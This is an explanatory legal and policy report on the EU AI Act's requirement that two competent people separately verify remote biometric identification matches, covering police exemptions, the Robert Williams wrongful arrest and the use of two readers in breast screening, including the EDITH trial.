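- The person who operates the system may be one of them. A guard who receives the alert can therefore count, provided that someone else verifies it too.
- They may come from "one or more entities". A shop could use its own guard and an employee of a remote monitoring company.
- It "could be sufficient" for the system to record their separate verifications automatically in its logs, so they need not sign a form as well.

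The recital's phrase "person operating or using the system" must mean the individual working with the system, because a company cannot be one of the two natural persons. The Act's definition of "operator" therefore doesn't fit here, since it covers businesses such as providers, deployers and importers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether the second reviewer may know the first one's answer. The Council added "separately" to a text that already required two people, so the word presumably rules out something the earlier text allowed. This is most likely a joint decision, in which two employees look at one screen, agree and record a single approval. On this reading, two individual approvals are enough, even if the guard first calls out "it's definitely her".

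A stricter reading would require each reviewer to decide before learning the other's answer. The rule's purpose supports this reading, because Recital 73 is concerned with incorrect matches, and priming the second reviewer with the first answer makes them less likely to catch one. Under the looser reading, most of the primed checks that observers saw in the Sydney hospital would count as separate.

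The strict reading, that the second reviewer must answer before seeing the first reviewer's answer, is better, though it remains an inference. The recital gives some support to the looser reading by adding that the requirement "should not pose unnecessary burden or delays", but hiding the first answer until the second is entered adds almost no burden or delay in a system that records both. A deployer that follows the strict reading also satisfies the looser one.

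Both reviewers will normally know what the software concluded, since they have to verify its identification. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14(4)(b) of the Act requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of this tendency, but Howard and colleagues' results suggest that awareness may not be enough.

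### Competence, training and authority

The Act does not define these three qualities or set a pass mark. Training is the easiest to document, but the Australian passport officers' results suggest that it is weak evidence that someone can compare faces. The article lists competence separately from training, so a deployer that can show only a course certificate has arguably met just part of the requirement. A face-matching test would be better evidence, and individual officers' scores varied enough to make one worthwhile.

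Authority must at least include the power to refuse. A junior guard who has to confirm whatever the store manager has approved lacks that power, even if both names are in the log. The article doesn't bar a manager and a subordinate from being the two reviewers, but a deployer that pairs them should make sure the subordinate can reject a match without asking anyone.

In 2026 lawmakers relaxed Article 4, which had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies now need only take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Lawmakers did not change the requirement in Article 14(5) that reviewers be competent and trained.

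### What the log must show

Article 12(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the minimum information that a remote biometric identification system must be able to log. The list includes the start and end of each use, the reference database, and the input data that led to a match. Point (d) adds the identity of the natural persons involved in verifying the results under Article 14(5).

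This would have helped in the Foodstuffs trial, where staff left some notes unclear or incomplete. An automatic entry with two names shows at least that two people took part. It also rules out a shared "security desk" login, which doesn't identify who used it.

A log that gave only the two people's names would meet the minimum in point (d), but an inspector could not tell from it whether the checks were separate. The recital refers to recording "the separate verifications by the different persons", which suggests one entry for each. A careful provider would also record each reviewer's answer, when they gave it, and whether the system hid the first answer from the second reviewer. AESIA similarly recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the responsible person finally did.

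Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. This gives a wrongly accused shopper some time to complain before the logs may be deleted.

### How a design rule binds the shop

Article 14(5) is one of a set of design requirements that the provider is responsible for meeting, although it reads like an instruction to the deployer. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build an oversight measure into the system or identify it for the deployer to carry out. A provider might program the software to withhold the "approach" message until two different users have confirmed the match. Or it might instead require the two checks in the instructions for use, which must describe the human oversight measures under Article 13.

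Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow those instructions when using the system, and Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff, but a shop that ignores an instruction to use two reviewers breaches Article 26(1).

This route is weak if the provider's instructions mention only one reviewer. The provider has then broken the Act, but a shop that follows the instructions has complied with Article 26(1). An authority could reply that Article 14(5) is meant to stop deployers from acting on unverified matches, and that the shop should have known the law. It is open to dispute under the Act whether the shop could be fined. A shop that develops a system for its own use cannot defend itself by saying it followed the provider's instructions, because it is also the provider.

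Under Article 99(4), breaches by either party carry a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies, so a shop with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

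Facial recognition that complies with the two-person rule can still be unlawful. The Commission's draft warns that listing a system as high-risk should not be taken as permission to use it, because data protection law and other rules still apply.

### Whether an AI can take one of the places

An AI cannot be either of the two people who check the result, however accurate it is, because the article requires natural persons. The article also gives authorities no power to approve a machine as a substitute. The log must identify natural persons as well.

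One person also can't meet the requirement by approving a match twice. A guard who confirms a match at the door and again from the control room is still only one natural person, and the rule explicitly requires two different people. A manager who countersigns without looking at the images doesn't count either, because both people have to verify the match as well as confirm it. The point about the countersignature is a strong inference from the verbs "verify" and "confirm".

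Article 14(5) does not prevent the use of a second algorithm before the human checks. That algorithm can dismiss alerts on its own, because dismissing an alert involves no action against the shopper, but it cannot reduce the number of people who must check the remaining alerts.

That limit can let more false matches through. If a shop had ten false alerts a day and each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of them, two reviewers with unrelated errors would let through 0.4 false matches a day. If a second algorithm removed nine of the ten alerts, a single reviewer would let through only 0.2, but this more accurate arrangement would be unlawful. The comparison slightly favors the algorithm, because the one alert it failed to remove would probably involve an unusually close lookalike. If the single reviewer wrongly confirmed 40% of such matches, the two arrangements would perform equally. The shop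 could lawfully combine the algorithm with two reviewers, which would let through fewer false matches than either arrangement unless the reviewers' errors overlapped completely.

Two people may also consult the same AI assistant, for example a program that describes the differences between two faces and suggests an answer. Article 14(5) doesn't ban such tools. But if both employees simply accept the suggestion, the assistant has made the decision, and it is hard to call that separate verification, though this is an inference. An inspector could rarely prove that this happened from a log, which would look the same as one left by two careful reviewers. A deployer that wants to use an assistant could show its answer only after both people have recorded their own, and log any change of mind as a new entry. The assistant could then prompt a second look without supplying both original answers.

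### Dates, guidance and standards

These requirements do not bind anyone before 2 December 2027. That date was set by an amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14(5). The Commission's consolidated text labels every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 14 has no such label.

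The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Standards matter because the Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it follows a harmonised standard, which EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU publishes in its Official Journal. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

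The most relevant draft standard is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It could specify what a log should contain and perhaps how to keep the two verifications separate. The international standard ISO/IEC 9868:2025 already covers biometric identification of people who take no active part in the capture of their data. It may help a provider design a system, but it is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not create a presumption that the system complies with Article 14(5).

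The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also unfinished. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, and the guidelines' download page, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), still had no final version in early December. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's article, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

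Those guidelines would settle only which systems the rule covers. The Commission plans separate guidelines on human oversight and the other duties of deployers, and said in May that it was preparing them in 2026. It would make sense for the Commission to explain there whether "separately" means that neither reviewer may see the other's answer.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Until then, the Spanish guide is one of the few official documents that suggest how to comply. AESIA developed it with companies in Spain's pilot scheme for testing AI under supervision, and dated it 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus. The guide is not binding and adds little to the text of Article 14(5). It says the deployer's governance model should include a procedure to ensure that two separate people verify each identification. Its worked examples are an insulin pump and a system for granting social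 aid, so it doesn't show how the procedure would apply to a facial recognition match.

AESIA's advice on automation bias is more useful. It proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice and correct it. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in staff training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

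*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the choice regulators face between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take far more resources. AESIA offers both a test with planted errors and a self-assessment questionnaire. The test is much more useful for the two-person rule, because only a test can show how many false matches the two checks stop, whereas a questionnaire can establish that a shop has a procedure for them.

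AESIA designed the test to assess individuals, but a deployer could adapt it for pairs by showing the same false matches to two reviewers who work separately and counting how many both accept. If that number is high, the deployer could try a different pair or change what the reviewers see.

Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of false matches in a test environment than in live use. People look harder when they know a session contains planted errors than they would at the end of a shift, and they find errors more easily when errors are common. The deployer can reduce the effect of frequent errors by planting false matches only about as often as the live system produces them, but the test must then be much longer to include enough of them.

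## Exemptions for police and border authorities, and police rules in other countries

In the EU, a supermarket guard will need a colleague to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, but a police officer may not need one. The second subparagraph of Article 14(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's copy, lifts the requirement for two natural persons when a system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, if EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate".

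Shops cannot use this exemption, even to catch thieves, because the Act defines law enforcement as work by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. A private body that detects crime for its own purposes is outside that definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Who can lift the requirement

Only lawmakers can decide that requiring a second reviewer is disproportionate. A police chief who is short of staff cannot make that decision, and neither can the officer on duty. The Act does not specify whether a parliament must pass a statute or whether a ministerial regulation is enough. An internal police instruction would probably not be enough, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows interference with rights only under "a law", as the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* point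 out.

A law that doesn't mention the two-person rule probably doesn't waive it either, because the word "considers" suggests that lawmakers must have weighed the requirement and rejected it. On this reading, the rule still applies if a statute lets police search for faces but doesn't mention reviewers.

Lawmakers could waive the rule for all police work or only for some of it. A narrow waiver fits the wording better, because whether the requirement is disproportionate depends on the circumstances. For example, requiring a second reviewer may be disproportionate at a remote border post at night but not in a detective's office.

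If the two-person rule is waived, not even one person has to confirm a match before the police act on it, unless national law requires it. The rest of Article 14 still requires a system that people can oversee, and Article 26(2) still requires the police to assign competent overseers, but neither provision requires anyone to confirm each match.

The exemption is also the only way under Article 14(5) for software to take over a second reviewer's work. A country could waive the two-person requirement and instead require one officer and a second algorithm. The algorithm would still not be a natural person, but the law would no longer require a second person.

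### What protects people during live searches

Article 5 of the Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also use it to look for suspects in crimes listed in an annex if, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the maximum sentence is at least four years.

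Each use of live identification needs authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In urgent cases the police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines add that a prosecutor who took part in the investigation may not count as independent. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use live identification.

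These are serious limits, but the judge authorises only the search. The judge normally decides before the cameras have picked anyone out, and so cannot know whether the software will pick out the right person. The two reviewers' job is to check whether it has.

Article 5(3) comes closer to doing that. It prohibits police from making any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. The European Commission gives the example of police arresting and imprisoning someone because of a facial recognition match, without further checks. It suggests that police ask whether the person was somewhere else at the time. This check would clear someone with a good alibi even if they closely resembled the suspect.

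However, the word "solely" means that even weak supporting evidence could take a decision outside the ban. The ban also covers less than the two-person rule, which applies to any "action or decision". Following someone through a station because of a match is an action, but it may have no legal effect and so fall outside the ban.

The Commission treats this ban as additional to Article 14 and mentions the exemption when it restates the two-person rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's overview omits the exemption, so its readers could wrongly conclude that police will always need two reviewers.

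### Searches of recordings

Police more often have a photograph or recording of an unknown person and want to identify them. Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, governs searches made later from such material. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They must get it in advance or request it within 48 hours.

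Police need no authorisation under this provision for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This is a large exception, and it would normally cover a detective trying to identify a thief from video of the theft.

Other safeguards apply even then. Police may not search without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They must document each use in the police file and submit annual reports to the supervisory authorities. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output. Member states may also pass stricter laws.

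Most of these rules do not apply yet. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but Article 26(10) and the two-person check will only apply from December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Whether any country has used the exemption

As of 5 December 2026, no EU or national law lifting the two-person requirement was publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists. Countries must notify the Commission of laws that allow live police use, but Article 14(5) does not require them to report a law that lifts the requirement. They have also had little reason to pass one quickly, since the requirement does not bind anyone yet.

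The closest example is Germany, where the Bundestag passed a new Federal Police Act at the second attempt on 25 September 2026, according to n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, approved it the same day, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports. The act allows live facial recognition, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026), so it would be a natural place for a waiver of the two-person check, but whether it contains one is unconfirmed. The government's original draft is not a reliable guide, because the Bundestag voted on a version that its interior committee had amended.

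Two other German bills would let authorities compare faces with photographs from the open internet. The first, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), dates from 26 May and covers the federal criminal police, the Federal Police and the asylum office. It neither requires two reviewers nor waives the requirement. It requires special training for staff who use automated data analysis, but not for staff who match faces. The asylum office would have to log "the person" who carries out a search, in the singular.

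The government addressed the two-person rule directly in the second bill, on criminal procedure, dated 1 July. The explanatory memorandum to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026) restates the rule correctly in most respects but describes the exemption as applying when the check would cause "disproportionate effort". This is looser than the Act because it omits the condition that EU or national law must have made that judgement, so a busy investigator could read it as permission to decide alone.

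The bill doesn't waive the check, and the memorandum describes a human one. Before a match can lead to further investigation, investigators must examine whether the facial features match and whether the photograph is genuine rather than AI-generated. The government did not say how many investigators must do this, and the bill would log the unit that ran the search but not the individuals. If the AI Act's requirements apply in full, the system will still have to record who verified the result.

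Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026) reports that experts at a Bundestag hearing on 21 September opposed the bills on broader grounds, calling them unconstitutional. In a separate case about biometric video surveillance in Frankfurt, the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte objects, among other things, that no binding rule sets the minimum similarity for a match (court filing, *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main*, 2026). A low minimum gives reviewers more false matches to check.

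Laws elsewhere have mostly dealt with other questions. France's 2023 law on automated camera analysis for the Olympics excluded facial recognition, so there were no matches to verify. Spain's draft AI law of March 2025 is mainly about supervision and penalties, and Italy's AI law of September 2025 left police use to later decrees. Hungary widened police facial recognition in March 2025 to cover petty offences, including attendance at a banned Pride march. A match there can therefore concern a very minor offence, but the change is not a known use of the exemption.

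### EU police and border databases

EU law can also lift the requirement, so the rules for the EU's own databases are relevant. Under the Prüm II Regulation of 2024, police forces can search one another's facial images. Before the other country releases a person's details, a qualified member of staff in the requesting country must confirm the match manually, but a second person does not have to.

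The regulation governing Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers and irregular migrants, similarly requires one expert trained in comparing faces to check any hit based on a facial image alone.

Neither regulation is a convincing example of the exemption, because the EU adopted both shortly before the AI Act and neither states that a second reviewer is disproportionate. For Prüm searches that count as remote biometric identification, the better view is that both rules apply, so one qualified person confirms the match under Prüm and a second must do so under the AI Act. Many Eurodac checks probably fall outside the two-person rule because the person concerned is in front of the camera.

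The same is true of the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers from outside the EU at its external borders. A border guard usually compares the traveller with the file under their own name. Where the AI Act applies to components of the EU's large migration and border databases, the version enacted in 2024 gave many existing components until the end of 2030 to comply.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

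In a Detroit case that Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times in June 2020, several people handled a match and none of them checked it independently. A man stole five watches from a Shinola store in October 2018. A loss-prevention contractor reviewed the store's video and sent the police a copy.

In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police compared a still from the video with 49 million photographs, using a system with algorithms from two companies. One of the results was an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. She sent it to Detroit in a report with a warning that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

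Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to the contractor. She picked Williams, although she had seen the thief only on video. A magistrate then approved an arrest warrant. In January 2020 officers handcuffed Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and one detective said the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

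There was a second check, and arguably a third, but they failed because each person relied on the earlier steps. The software had found someone who looked like the thief, and the examiner selected him for that reason. The contractor then judged the same resemblance from her memory of the same video. The magistrate relied on the contractor's identification, and Williams alleged in his lawsuit that the warrant request left out facts that would have shown how weak it was. The police had not established where Williams was at the time of the theft.

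The AI Act's main rule might have helped, because it requires reviewers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". It would be hard to argue that a store contractor meets that standard, so a second trained examiner would have had to look at the images. A good lookalike might have fooled that examiner too, but the examiner would not have been working from memory.

If a country had waived the two-person rule, far fewer safeguards would have remained. The search was a first attempt to identify an unknown thief, so it would probably have needed no authorisation under Article 26(10). The ban on decisions based solely on the system's output would still have applied, but the police could have cited the line-up as further evidence, even though it resulted from the match and added almost nothing to it.

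### How many reviewers police need elsewhere

Detroit adopted a two-person rule after the state police ran the search but before officers arrested Williams. The policy, from September 2019, required at least one other examiner to corroborate a possible match and a supervisor to approve it. It was still in force in February 2023, when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, the pregnant woman they wrongly accused of carjacking.

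In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed to limit what police can do after the examiners have finished. Police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before putting them in a line-up. Officers must also be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The city agreed to audit its cases since 2017 and paid Williams $300,000.

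The table compares Detroit's rule with others.

| Rule | Who must review a match | Is a second person required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, main rule | Two people with competence, training and authority | Yes |
| EU AI Act, after a waiver | Nobody specified for each match | No |
| Prüm II | One qualified member of staff | No |
| Detroit | Two examiners, then a supervisor | Yes |
| Washington State | "One or more" trained people who can change the decision | No |
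| England and Wales, guidance on live use | An officer, who decides whether to approach the person | No |

Washington's 2020 statute requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and, unusually, defines the term. The reviewer must be trained in what the system can and can't do and in how to interpret its output, and must have authority to change the decision. The AI Act requires similar qualities, but Washington requires only one reviewer who has them. Police in Washington also may not use a facial recognition result as the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion required for an arrest.

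Maryland's 2024 statute has a stricter version of that rule. Police may use a facial recognition result to establish probable cause only if they also have evidence they obtained independently. Requiring independent evidence addresses the mistake in the Williams case more directly than requiring a second examiner would, because a line-up built around the match would be difficult to describe as independent.

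In England and Wales, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published guidance on live facial recognition in 2022. Under the guidance, a human must decide whether to act on an alert. The officer on the street may get advice from an operator but doesn't need a second person to agree. The Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that officers reviewed every match, but the court said this was not enough, because people also make mistakes when they identify others.

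### Is the exemption justified?

EU lawmakers gave almost no reasons for the exemption. Recital 73, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, refers only to the "specificities" of police, migration, border and asylum work. Supporters can add arguments about speed, staffing and the courts.

Some live searches are urgent enough to justify an exemption. If a camera picks out a suspected attacker at a station, people could die while police wait for a second reviewer. Speed is a poor reason to exempt most searches of recordings. Ten months passed between the search that produced Williams's photograph and his arrest, and a second examiner would have needed a small fraction of that time.

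Staffing is a more general problem, especially at small border posts. But the two reviewers may come from different organisations, so a central office could provide the second reviewer for many posts. The German government's May bill suggests what this might cost. It budgets €770,000 a year for six extra positions at the federal criminal police to match faces on the internet, or about €130,000 per position. One person in such a position could be the second reviewer in many cases, since a comparison often takes minutes. The same bill sets aside more than €20 million a year for the federal share of a data analysis platform.

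Courts protect people whom police wrongly identify, but mostly afterwards. According to the German memorandum, defence lawyers can inspect the file and challenge the match, and a trial court may order an expert report. By then the person may have spent months in custody. In Williams's case, a magistrate approved the arrest in advance.

Opponents argue that the exemption weakens the check where mistakes do the most damage. A mistake by a supermarket can get someone thrown out, but a mistake by the police or an asylum office can lead to imprisonment or a rejected asylum claim. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Act creates a "parallel legal framework" for police and migration authorities. In a law journal note, Ibsais (2025) argues that the Act's loopholes for border control could worsen discrimination against refugees and asylum seekers.

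The Act's recitals support them. *Recital 32* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says live identification is risky because its effects are immediate and there are "limited opportunities for further checks or corrections", which is a reason to check more carefully beforehand. In the earlier face-matching example, removing the second reviewer would let through five times as many false matches if the two reviewers' errors were unrelated.

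A narrow waiver is therefore much easier to justify than a general one. A national law could let a single officer act on a live alert when someone's life is in danger, and require a second trained reviewer to confirm the match as soon as the danger has passed. There is usually time for both reviewers to check a match from a search of recordings, so it is hard to see why the requirement would be disproportionate there.

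## Two readers in cancer screening: what the rules say about who may read

Breast screening programmes had two people check each image long before EU lawmakers wrote a similar rule for facial recognition. Software has come closer to replacing one of the two people in breast screening than in police or shop surveillance. German and French rules require both readers to be doctors, while a Stockholm hospital uses a program as one of the two. The NHS began a large trial in November 2026 to help decide what Britain should do.

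### From X-ray to recall

In England the programme invites women for screening from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday, normally every three years. A mammographer takes two X-ray images of each breast. Later, a first reader examines the images and records an opinion, usually that they look normal or that the woman should come back for more tests. A second reader then does the same.

If both readers consider the images normal, the woman gets a letter and hears nothing more until the next screening round. If both recommend recall, the clinic invites her back for an assessment, which may include more X-rays, an ultrasound scan and a biopsy. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel decides. Most women who are recalled turn out not to have cancer.

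Double reading works best when the second reader does not know the first reader's opinion. German rules require two independent readings, but not all British centres have hidden the first result from the second reader. In France, the second reader can always infer the first result, as explained below.

Reading the images is repetitive. Fewer than 1% of them show signs of cancer, according to Cambridge University figures reported by 张 (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for the news agency Xinhua. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, so double reading requires about 4.2 million readings before any arbitration. This workload explains much of the interest in having software do half of the readings.

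### Britain: one person by law, two by programme

The British requirement for two readers does not come from the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 (IR(ME)R), which protect people who have X-rays. *Guidance for the implementation of the IR(ME)R Regulations 2017* explains how clinics should apply those regulations. A working party of experts wrote it for the English breast screening programme, and it was last updated on 27 September 2024.

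Regulation 12(9) requires a recorded "clinical evaluation" of each exposure, which means that someone interprets the image and documents the result. One evaluation satisfies this requirement. The second reading is a rule of the screening programme, which has "2 image readers independently providing clinical evaluation" of each set of images. The programme could therefore drop its second human reader without changing the regulations.

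A screening programme could not replace both human readers with AI. According to the guidance, the regulations mean that "a person must be involved" in evaluating every exposure and that AI may not interpret images alone.

The guidance makes evaluating an image a task for an "operator", defined as "any person who is entitled to carry out practical aspects of an exposure", and the employer gives that entitlement. An operator who reads mammograms also needs specialist training and a recognised qualification in interpreting breast images. They need not be a doctor, and many NHS readers are radiographers.

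Software is not a "person" in English legislation, and the duties of an operator also suggest that software cannot be one. Operators must read and follow the employer's procedures, take part in team meetings, and sign their own training records alongside the trainer. A program could be scored on a test, but it could not do these things in any ordinary sense.

"Image reader" is a looser term. The guidance refers to an "AI image reader", so a reader evidently does not have to be human. If a clinic uses one, the human reader "remains responsible for the clinical evaluation". In Britain, software can therefore be a reader without being an operator, which would be enough for it to serve as the second reader but not as the first.

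In September 2024 that possibility was only theoretical, because the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS on screening, had not approved AI for use in the programme.

### The committee's reasons

The UK National Screening Committee first considered the question in a 2020 review by researchers at the University of Warwick. Its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) did not recommend AI in breast screening.

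The committee thought AI might reduce workload, missed cancers and unnecessary recalls, or might increase them. It did not argue that only a human can read a mammogram, but it rated the evidence for AI as very low quality. Performance varied between settings, and there were no good British studies. Nobody knew how well the software found different types of cancer or worked for different ethnic groups. No one had compared a whole screening pathway that included AI with the existing one, so it was unclear how human readers would behave when they could see the program's results.

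That last gap is the most important. An AI may be more accurate than the reader it replaces and still make screening worse if the remaining reader becomes less careful or defers to it. The experiments on nurses and face matching described earlier found signs of both problems. Measuring them in screening requires a study of the whole pathway.

During the consultation, the mammography company Hologic urged the UK National Screening Committee to introduce AI gradually, starting with triage, in which software sorts images by risk before anyone reads them. Another respondent suggested then using AI as a second reader. The committee replied that gradual introduction was unlikely to be feasible because each use raised its own problems and needed its own studies. This objection is sound because software that sorts images changes what the human knows before reading, whereas software that reads second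 can leave the first reader's opinion unaffected, so good results in one role are weak evidence for the other.

*Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2022), the final review, appeared in February 2022. People still cite it as the British position, but the UK National Screening Committee had described it as exploratory and expected to need another review within one to three years. On 17 May 2023 the committee invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective study (UK National Screening Committee, 2023). The government announced the resulting trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), on World Cancer Day 2025, in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*.

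Cambridge University announced on 23 November 2026 that the EDITH trial had started in Cambridgeshire. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment had begun. According to 张, the NHS will change its reading procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice. In Britain, therefore, AI may take a reader's place only within the trial.

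### What EDITH lets the software do

The trial will include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Its entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three ways of reading, which the researchers allocate at random to whole clinic days:

- Two human experts read the images, as they do now.
- One human expert reads the images, and AI replaces the second reader.
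- AI reads first and sorts the images. One expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer, and two read those with a high likelihood. If the likelihood is very high, the case always goes to arbitration.

If the groups are equal in size, about 220,000 women will have their images read in each way.

When AI is the second reader, the human gives an opinion before the software is used, so the software cannot influence it. In the sorting group, experts know the AI's result when they read, and only one person sees the images labelled "low likelihood". That label may make the reader less willing to recall a woman, much as the label "different people" made Howard and colleagues' volunteers less willing to call two faces a match.

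According to the register entry, at least one human will look at every image, with "final decisions about cancer detection made by at least two human experts". The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) repeats this almost word for word. The requirement for two experts can't be literally true of every decision. If the AI gives a low score and the one expert who reads the images finds nothing, there is no disagreement to arbitrate, so only one human has decided that the woman can go. The requirement makes sense if it refers to decisions to recall a woman, which the trial leaves to human arbitration when the readers disagree.

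The difference matters because a mistaken all-clear can leave a cancer to grow for three years, while a mistaken recall causes worry and unnecessary tests. On this reading, the trial keeps a second human for decisions that may lead to an unnecessary recall and removes one from many decisions that may miss a cancer. This could still be the better arrangement if the software catches more of the first reader's misses than a second person would. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes a retrospective NHS study that gives some reason to think it might. But a woman who read the information sheet could reasonably believe that two people had cleared her.

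Women who opt out of the study before or during their appointment have their images read by two experts without AI. Anyone whose images the software can't process, for example because of breast implants, also gets two human readers. Women who agree to take part won't know which group they are in.

The researchers have set a higher standard for finding cancers than for avoiding recalls. They want the group read with AI to have at least one more detected cancer per 1,000 women than the group with two human readers, or about 220 more in a group of 220,000. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000, or about 440. If AI only matched the second reader, it would fail the test for finding cancers, even though it would have saved readers a great deal of time. Ministers might then have to decide whether "as safe and effective" is enough.

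They will also have to decide when to act. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028. The first analysis will come before researchers can count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and are the best sign of what readers missed. The final analysis needs a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. For the last women to enrol, that means late 2031 or later.

Some of the pressure to act sooner comes from staff shortages. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Ireland's health service is "exploring" AI for breast screening because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers take the images, so software that only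 reads them would do little about that shortage.

### Doctors, radiologists and readers in other programmes

German rules are stricter than British ones and come from a different kind of source. The Federal Joint Committee, in which doctors, hospitals and health insurers set the terms of statutory health care, issues a directive on detecting cancer early. The directive binds everyone who provides screening under the statutory system. Both the directive and the contract between doctors and insurers require two independent readings and describe the reader as an *Arzt*, a doctor. The contract also requires readers to handle at least 5,000 screening cases a year. If either reader sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with the doctor responsible for the local programme.

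The word *Arzt* (doctor) excludes software and even an experienced radiographer. German doctors may still use AI as an aid. In PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023, radiologists could use software that marked some images as normal and warned them if they had passed over a suspicious one. Two radiologists still read each woman's images, so the study did not require a change to the rule. To let software be one of the two readers, the Federal Joint Committee and the parties to the contract would have to amend their texts.

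France sets its requirements in a ministerial order with a detailed specification for the programme. Both readers must be radiologists, a term that again excludes software. The first radiologist reads the images while the woman is still at the clinic and can order more tests at once if something looks wrong. The second, at a regional centre, reads only the images that the first has judged normal or benign.

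The French second reader is therefore primed by the first one's conclusion, as most of the second nurses in the Sydney hospital were. The second reader can also add a suspicion but can't overrule one. In principle, this makes the French second reader's role unusually suitable for software. The first radiologist's opinion would not affect a program unless someone entered it, and the program's mistakes could cause extra recalls but could not cancel a recall that a radiologist had ordered. It would still miss cancers that a second radiologist might have found.

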